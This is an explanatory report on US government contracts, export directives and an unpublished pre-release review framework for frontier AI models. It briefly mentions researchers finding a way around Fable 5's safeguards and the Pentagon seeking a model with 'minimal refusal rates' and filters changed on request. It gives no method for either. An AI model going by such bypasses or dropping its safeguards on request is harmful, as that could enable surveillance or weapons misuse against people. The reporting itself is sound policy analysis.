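# Secret agreements between governments and frontier AI companies, and how the public can scrutinize them

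## What do governments and AI companies agree on, and what is kept from the public?

On September 29, 2026, executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on camera at the White House. The accord is a short set of safety promises, and President Trump posted its text online. Two months earlier, his administration had finished a framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. By mid-October, it had still shown that framework only to companies it chose.

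Both documents are among a growing number of agreements between governments and frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy these models for their offices and armed forces and test them for dangers. Lately they have also tried to influence when a model is released and who may use it first. They settle much of this directly with the companies, often without a statutory basis or a published text. The best-documented cases are American.

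A few US bodies appear in most of these agreements. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within that department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers.

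### The kinds of agreement

The simplest kind of agreement is a procurement contract, in which the government pays a company for goods or services. A contracting officer signs for the government, and the contract binds both sides. In August 2025, for example, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, added Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the catalogue those agencies buy from. A 2006 transparency law requires the government to post the recipient, amount and purpose of most awards on a public website. The law does not require the government to publish the contract itself, and it exempts classified information.

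Congress created other transaction agreements for research and prototypes and exempted them from most procurement rules. The Defense Department used them in July 2025 for deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Like ordinary contracts, these agreements are binding and are signed by an authorized Pentagon official, but no law requires the department to publish the text. Most of what the public knows about the wording comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which resulted from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions.

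A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding. The US AI Safety Institute signed one each with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the institute's parent agency, NIST, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release and would suggest safety improvements in return. No law required the institute to publish the memoranda, and the announcement summarizes them without including their text. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

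The Accord is a voluntary commitment, a promise that a company makes to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it. Company executives signed it alongside the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump chose to post the text of this unenforceable agreement, though no law required him to.

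A government can make an informal request without any signed document. In June 2026 ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relied on a single unnamed source for this account, but OpenAI confirmed the substance a day later. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. About 20 companies got the model first, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The request had no legal force, and no law required anyone to disclose it. The public learned of it through a leaked staff memo, an unnamed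 source and OpenAI's decision to mention it.

A government order can end up looking like cooperation. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an export license before letting any foreign national use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the letter to export-control law but regards its reach as novel, since Commerce had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not make letters of this type public.

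Two weeks later the language had changed. In a second letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 and wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the restrictions again. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the government earlier access to models, staff to work beside official testers and a share of its computing power. Some of this was real partnership, because the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But anyone who read only the closing section, on deeper collaboration, would not learn that the two sides had worked it out while an order kept Anthropic's newest products off the market.

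The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export order was an implicit threat to every other lab, and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. This argument has some support. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If so, the government issued an order after a company refused a request. The evidence that OpenAI was coerced is weaker. The source who spoke to Axios said that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had similar hacking abilities. The public record does not show whether OpenAI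 complied out of fear, out of a shared worry about cyberattacks, or to get its model out sooner.

### What each side wants

The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the clearest guide to what the government wants. In it, Trump told several agencies to design the framework for reviewing models. Developers could ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities the NSA judges strong enough in a classified test. If it is, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Trusted partners are organizations that may use such a model before its general release, and officials would help select them.

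The Commerce Department directly controlled who could get Mythos 5. Lutnick's second letter listed in an annex the organizations that could have the model without a license, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The Pentagon also wants working tools for fighting, logistics and intelligence, and early warning of developments in AI. The Intercept found that under the 2025 agreements, the companies were to brief officials on where AI is heading and forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the outlet that it was a conflict of interest for companies to forecast the dangers of their own products.

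The labs want revenue, but that cannot be their only reason for signing. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and a $200 million contract ceiling is tiny by comparison. The Pentagon agreements also give the labs cleared access, which is harder to get than revenue. The labs can receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats, and OpenAI's amended deal places its engineers inside military units.

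Labs also want the government's goodwill. Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could hinder Anthropic's stock market listing, as could the risk that officials switch off its models whenever they see fit. Above all, labs want to be free to release their models, because each week of delay helps their competitors. This puts them in conflict with the government. OpenAI described its limited preview as the strongest path to broad availability within weeks. In other words, it accepted some limits now so that it could release widely soon.

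Labs do not always prefer secrecy. Anthropic has asked for a durable, transparent process, set in regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. But secret rules can benefit the companies that know them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have seen the review framework are the big ones, while developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, were mostly absent from the preview.

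### Three reasons why something is not public

People tend to call all of this "classified", and most of it is not.

The government classifies information by formal order when disclosure could harm national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. In his June order, Trump specified that the benchmarking process used to decide whether a model is a covered frontier model would be classified.

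Commercial confidentiality protects business information that a company gives to a government and normally keeps private, such as prices, technical designs or unreleased products. It applies even if releasing the information would not threaten national security. When the Pentagon released the prototype agreements, it blacked out descriptions of newly added deliverables, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. That makes it hard to tell which interest each redaction protects.

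Some documents are unpublished because nobody chose to publish them. The review framework seems to be the leading example. Trump ordered a classified test, but he neither classified the framework around it nor required anyone to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The White House declined to explain itself to Axios. Parts of the framework may be classified or contain company secrets, but outsiders cannot check. As of October 13, the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

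How a document can be scrutinized depends on why it isn't public. Only an overseer with a clearance can review a classified document. If a document contains business secrets, officials can often cut a few lines and release the rest. If it is merely unpublished, someone with the authority can decide to post it.

### Four layers of a deal, and five tests of an overseer

Secrecy can cover any of four parts of a deal: its existence, its terms, the reasons for those terms, and what the parties do under it.

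Some deals are kept secret entirely, so the public cannot ask about them. The Commerce Department did not announce its June 12 order, and the public learned of it that day because Anthropic announced it. A deal's terms can stay secret long after the public learns that it exists, as with the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, which officials announced only in general terms. The government's reasons can also be withheld. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. What the parties do under a deal is often hidden most closely, sometimes even from the company. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not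 know.

Scrutiny can come from many quarters, including FOIA requesters, legislatures, courts and the press. Five tests allow a comparison between them.

1. Access: can the overseer see the deal? The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon agreements, but many were heavily redacted.
2. Time: does it see the deal early enough to matter? Those pages reached readers more than a year after the companies had signed.
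3. Expertise: can it judge what it sees? Commerce acted on a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do everything in the report. An overseer that cannot run such a comparison has to take somebody's word for it.
4. Telling the public: may it report what it found? CAISI has both the models and the specialists, yet in June 2026 the White House issued a directive curbing its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal.
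5. Changing the outcome: can it alter or stop the deal? A newspaper cannot order anyone to do anything. A court can: after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred its services from government use, a federal judge overturned the decision.

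## What do the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs say?

No complete signed text of a Pentagon agreement with a frontier lab is public. The FOIA lawsuit revealed some of the wording, OpenAI published a few clauses to defend its deal, and unnamed people described other terms to reporters. These partial accounts are not entirely consistent.

### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave the first official account of its deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in a short announcement on July 14, 2025. The four companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system works through a task over several steps. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support.

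The contract pages that The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon was buying more than software, and that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

All four agreements include a clause under which the companies and the department share information with each other. The companies give the department access to their best models and brief it on how those models perform. The department may give the companies test data, threat briefings and its own plans for adopting AI. Google is also to brief the department on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings.

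All four companies also promised to comment on the department's plans for adopting frontier AI, so that the military can get the technology at the scale it needs. They therefore help shape the department's plans for using their own products. There is a decent reason for this, since the labs know better than anyone what their next models will be able to do. But those plans would also be valuable to competitors outside the four.

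Engineers and policy experts from each lab are to join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated situation and decide how to respond. The labs must also give the department the risk forecasts that Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer, called a conflict of interest. She also said that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

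The Pentagon bought more than it first ordered, but the public cannot tell what the extra items are because the government blacked out their descriptions in later versions of the contract.

### What "any lawful use" means

The best-known dispute over these deals concerns "any lawful use" clauses, which let the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the company's own usage policy says. In a January 9 memo to senior leaders on AI strategy, Hegseth ordered acquisition officials to put this language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8 (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that a military use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

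A red line is a use that the company refuses to support even if it is legal.

Suppose a Navy command in San Diego buys a year of phone-location records covering the whole city, along with residents' web-browsing histories. It wants an AI model to combine them and list the people whose movements and reading suggest contact with foreign agents. The command has no warrant, and its lawyers conclude that it does not need one because anybody could have bought the records. An any-lawful-use clause would allow this use on the basis of the lawyers' opinion, while a red line against mass domestic surveillance would prohibit it regardless of that opinion.

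The example is plausible. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' GPS coordinates without a warrant, and that the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

The law sets even fewer limits on weapons. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can change the directive itself, and Warren asked whether it plans to.

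The Pentagon argues that software for national defense must be available for every lawful purpose, and that a private company should not decide which of those purposes to allow. This is a serious argument because a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and a software vendor does not. Companies can also easily change their own limits. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban a year later.

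The reply is that the law was written when nobody could read all the data. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that some forms of mass surveillance are legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can turn scattered purchased records into a full picture of anyone's life. The two sides disagree about whether existing law is a good enough limit on surveillance when AI removes the old practical limits. A contract can't settle that question, but its wording determines who has the final say in the meantime.

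### What Anthropic refused to sign

By February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model in the military's classified systems. Anthropic restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that these restrictions were both written into the contract and built into the model as safeguards. The Pentagon wanted the contractual and technical restrictions removed.

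Accounts differ on what was being negotiated. The Intercept describes a follow-up deal for classified networks, which Anthropic would not sign without the two prohibitions. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a request to change an existing contract, which Anthropic was happy to keep but also willing to let end. The second account fits better with Claude already running on classified networks, and it would mean that Anthropic turned down new terms for work it was already doing.

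Amodei published his refusal on February 26. He wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a supply chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense. He added that the last two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential. Anthropic said that revised wording sent by the Pentagon made "virtually no progress" on either of the two uses, according to Fortune (2026).

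The two exclusions were narrower than the public argument sometimes suggested. Amodei supported AI for foreign intelligence and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defense. He said that today's models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability. The exclusions also did not cover targeting in which a human makes the final decision. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

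### What xAI and Google accepted

xAI was the first to take the Pentagon's terms. A defense official confirmed in late February that the company had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. Little else is known about the deal. When The Intercept published its findings in September, it was still waiting for the government to release xAI's and Google's agreements for classified networks.

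Google followed in late April, amending its existing contract to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The technology outlet The Information first reported the deal, and most of what the public knows about the terms comes from that report. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that the full details are classified and that an anonymous source inside the company described the limits.

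By these accounts, the two sides agreed that the military should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a provision that gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

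In the San Diego case, these terms would probably let the Navy go ahead. The phrase about human oversight can apply to weapons alone or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, having an officer check the model's list might be enough to satisfy the contract. If it applies only to weapons, the surveillance would go against the agreed wording, but Google would still have no veto over an operation that the government considers lawful. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

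Google says selling access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. It can also limit its involvement by staying out of projects, but it has to do so before it signs a contract. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

On May 1 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" but includes none of the terms. Two months later Senator Warren sent a letter asking for the full text. She also asked whether all eight companies had signed the same language, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the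 Pentagon had offered anyone narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. Since a senator had to ask, outsiders cannot assume that the terms are uniform.

### Three sources on OpenAI's deal

Among the companies with classified-network deals, only OpenAI has published any of its contract's wording. The public also has a heavily redacted government copy of the contract and a disputed earlier document.

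OpenAI reached its deal on February 27, a day after Amodei's refusal, and defended it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and quoted the clauses.

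The quoted clauses are weaker than the red lines. The first lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The sentence on weapons bars the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", so it forbids nothing if no rule requires that control. The sentence on surveillance similarly requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and a list of existing laws and orders, and it rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Navy's lawyers in San Diego would say that their monitoring meets both conditions.

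OpenAI added stricter wording on March 2, after a public backlash. Under it, the military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking that relies on commercially acquired personal data. On a plain reading, this changes the answer in the San Diego example to no. OpenAI also wrote that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed on the surveillance language but had not formally signed it as of March 3.

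Critics objected to the wording of the published clauses. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Agencies that gather huge amounts of foreign data have long treated the data they also collect on Americans as "incidental", and have considered the practice legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers on citizens from databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but the clauses do leave "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring" undefined.

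Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on controls over how its models are deployed. It says that the models run only in the cloud, that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and other safeguards around the model), and that cleared staff stay involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the deal does not allow. This argument is reasonable for a drone that steers itself, but weaker for a model in a data center that picks targets for someone else's drone.

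The company also says that the contract holds the department to today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if those rules change later. This would be important because the department can rewrite its own directives. But the published clauses contain no explicit commitment to this. They give an issue date for Directive 3000.09 but otherwise refer to "applicable" law and directives, which normally means those in force at the time.

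The second source is the amended contract dated February 27, which the government released in the lawsuit. Under it, embedded OpenAI engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. This matches the promise in OpenAI's post to provide engineers to help the government, but the post also promised safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The amendment's "System Oversight" section may describe what those researchers can see or stop, but the government blacked out all of it.

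The Intercept found no such heading in the documents it has for Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

The third and most contentious source, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), reports that a version of the contract labelled P00003 called for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request. A separate form shows that both sides signed off on the contents of P00003 on February 6.

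OpenAI says that it rejected this language, that the department agreed to remove it, and that the document is an early draft. The Pentagon also calls it a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to look into it.

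OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such wording. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase is not in any current contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). His statement would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6 and a later amendment had removed it.

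### What the fragments prove

The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that would rarely refuse. OpenAI says the department proposed the language, and the request fits Hegseth's January memo, which called for models without usage-policy limits.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever signed the clause. The signature form and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did, but both parties now say that it did not. Either way, the document reveals little about the classified deal. On February 19, nearly two weeks after the signature, a spokesperson told Axios that classified work would require "a new or modified agreement" (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). So P00003 probably did not cover that work, and the February 27 amendment came later in any case. A low refusal rate also does not prove that a model has no limits. Military users routinely ask about explosives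 and enemy weapons, and a cautious consumer chatbot may refuse questions that are ordinary for them.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, says the documents as a whole cast doubt on the limits the labs have announced. She points out that the labs agreed in 2025 to help the military with "autonomous systems" and later publicly set firm red lines against autonomous weapons. Her broader point is convincing, since the contracts show a much closer partnership than the official announcements suggested. It is less clear that the labs contradicted themselves on autonomous weapons. The 2025 contracts have the companies refine models for use in areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". That last term can cover unarmed vehicles and research, and Anthropic offered to do research on autonomous weapons while refusing to power them.

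Evans, replying for OpenAI, told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines and that the signed agreement reflects the same restrictions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But in the part of the agreement that OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applies only if some other rule already requires human control. The unpublished part may well be stricter; if it isn't, Evans's summary overstates the restrictions. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said in March that OpenAI could clear this up only by releasing the contract. Six months later the government released the amendment with its oversight section blacked out, which left the question unresolved.

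The other labs' contract terms matter more now that the Pentagon is phasing out Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the switch included all the work on Maven, the military data platform run by Palantir, where users now have newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Anthropic was still fighting its designation in court. Michael defended the change by saying that it had been a mistake to depend on one model. The change also moves classified work from a company that insisted on two contractual exclusions to companies that accepted "lawful use" as the starting point.

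## How did the US come to review AI models under unpublished rules?

The Pentagon's contracts cover models that the government buys. In 2026 the Trump administration also began reviewing models that were not yet on sale, and by August it had written review rules that only a few companies have read. Officials had already held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models while they were still drafting the rules.

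### A rejected draft and a shorter order

The Center for American Progress traces the review system to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials drafted an executive order on AI security. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group. Trump said he rejected it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

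The administration considered a 90-day review period but cut it to 30 days in the final order, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls the earlier version mandatory, while Axios describes it as a voluntary reporting system. If The Next Web is right, Trump gave up a formal power over AI releases in early June, and his Commerce Department improvised a substitute within two weeks.

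Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, in private on June 2. The Federal Register published the full text as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 3 calls for the classified test of hacking ability and the framework around it. Trump gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to produce both.

Trump classified the test but not the framework, and policymakers expected to see the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* treats the threshold for a covered model as classified too, a natural reading because officials set the threshold through the test. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

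The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, pointed out in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warned that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or had too little time to find risks.

### Ninety minutes to comply

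Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department acted on a model without waiting for the framework. Anthropic received the department's export-control letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The report that prompted the directive came from researchers at Amazon, according to a later Anthropic statement summarized in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently also helped trigger the directive, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

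Because the government did not publish the letter, outside lawyers had to work out its legal basis from secondhand accounts. Just Security, relying on media reports, thought the department had probably used its power to privately "inform" a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used that power to stop sales of chips to China. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, names two other provisions, on emerging technologies and on foreign military-intelligence users. The two accounts imply different dangers, and the public cannot tell which one the department had in mind.

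The directive also cut off people the June 2 order was supposed to help. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries.

According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release but objected to how Commerce had done it. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days. By then, Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique the Amazon researchers had found.

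### A limited release without an order

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Commerce let selected organizations have Mythos 5 again. Officials had requested the limit without any public order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The model came out the next day, according to Forlini (2026), thirteen days after the preview began.

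OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which leaves unclear whether officials approved the partners or only received a list. The government has since described officials clearing partners, in a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy brought to get records about the framework. On October 30 the government gave the group a Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency is withholding and the legal exemption it claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index, which lists 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, in which officials told labs which trusted partners they had cleared for early access. Nearly all are emails. The government says the partners came from confidential customer lists sent to ONCD, the White House cyber office.

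So the labs seem to supply the partners' names, and officials seem to approve them. The earliest record dates from the day before OpenAI's preview, though it could concern Anthropic, which was also waiting for clearance that week. Either way, officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. By the end of July, when the rules did not yet exist, the government had intervened in the releases of two labs and had early access to a model from a third.

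### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

On July 14 the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software security flaws. Section 2 of Trump's June order had required it. The withdrawn May draft, which Gizmodo published, contained the plan in almost the same words.

Capable models can find software flaws faster than developers can fix them. Several companies may also scan the same program and report the same flaw, while nobody gets to a more dangerous one. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which need fixing first and helps distribute the patches. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

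Trump did not explain in the order how GOLD EAGLE relates to the model review, but the two complement each other. A bank or power company that gets a powerful model before hackers do can look for security flaws in its own systems, and it then needs somewhere to report any it finds.

The government has not said which companies take part, on what terms or under what legal authority, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a September 1 court filing. The one known legal support is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives liability and disclosure protections to companies that share information about threats. The act was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official admitted that without a renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Funding is also uncertain, because the Treasury did not specifically request money for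 the clearinghouse for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How a model is said to pass through the review

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been completed by the deadline. The government's copy is dated July 31. Officials went through it with invited companies on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of its contents, based on several unnamed people briefed on those meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who confirmed part of that account. The table separates what the order states from what came out later.

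| Step | Stated in the order | Reported since, mostly from unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lab submits a model | Taking part is voluntary | Officials want models close to release rather than early versions | Whether a lab can withdraw a model partway through |
| 2. Officials decide whether it is covered | The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of the classified test | A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks | The threshold, and what "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
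| 3. The government examines it | Access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | Secure storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access, and reviewers from several offices | What reviewers look for besides hacking ability |
| 4. The lab and officials choose trusted partners | They choose together | Officials clear names taken from customer lists (from the government's own index) | Who the partners are, why officials accept or reject them, and whether foreign governments qualify |
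| 5. The partners use the model | The aim is to protect critical infrastructure | Nothing specific | How long this stage lasts |
| 6. The lab releases the model | The section authorizes no licensing requirement | Nothing specific | What happens if officials object |

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", and public release comes later still, though press accounts often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. If a lab hands over a finished model on March 1 and the government uses its full period, the partners get the model on March 31. If they then have it to themselves for thirteen days, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-5.6, everyone else gets it on April 13. The order sets no limit on the partners' stage, so the delay could be much longer.

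It is unclear whom the reported limit on employees covers, because Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan and Protect Democracy both take it to mean the lab's own staff. That rule would be strict, since labs use unreleased models in their own research, and Nolan points out that earlier proposals for regulating AI often did not cover this internal use. But the order mentions insider risk only when discussing the government's access to a model, so Axios's sources may have been describing limits on officials. Those would be an ordinary security measure and would not burden the labs. The framework's text could show which reading is correct.

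Even on the stricter reading, the review comes late. If officials prefer to test models that are nearly ready for release, a lab may have been using a model internally for weeks before the government tests it.

The reported definition of a covered model also differs from the order's. Trump asked for a threshold based on hacking ability and did not distinguish between open and closed models. The reported framework leaves out open models, and Axios's sources said it disclaims any restriction on them after release. It also refers to national security risks in general, which could cover much more than hacking.

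The open-model exemption may not last. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it on August 5, and The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the same day that officials were considering ending it. A staged release is impractical for open models, because nobody can limit a downloadable model to trusted partners once it is public, but the government could still test one beforehand. The exemption also means the review misses the Chinese open models that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most.

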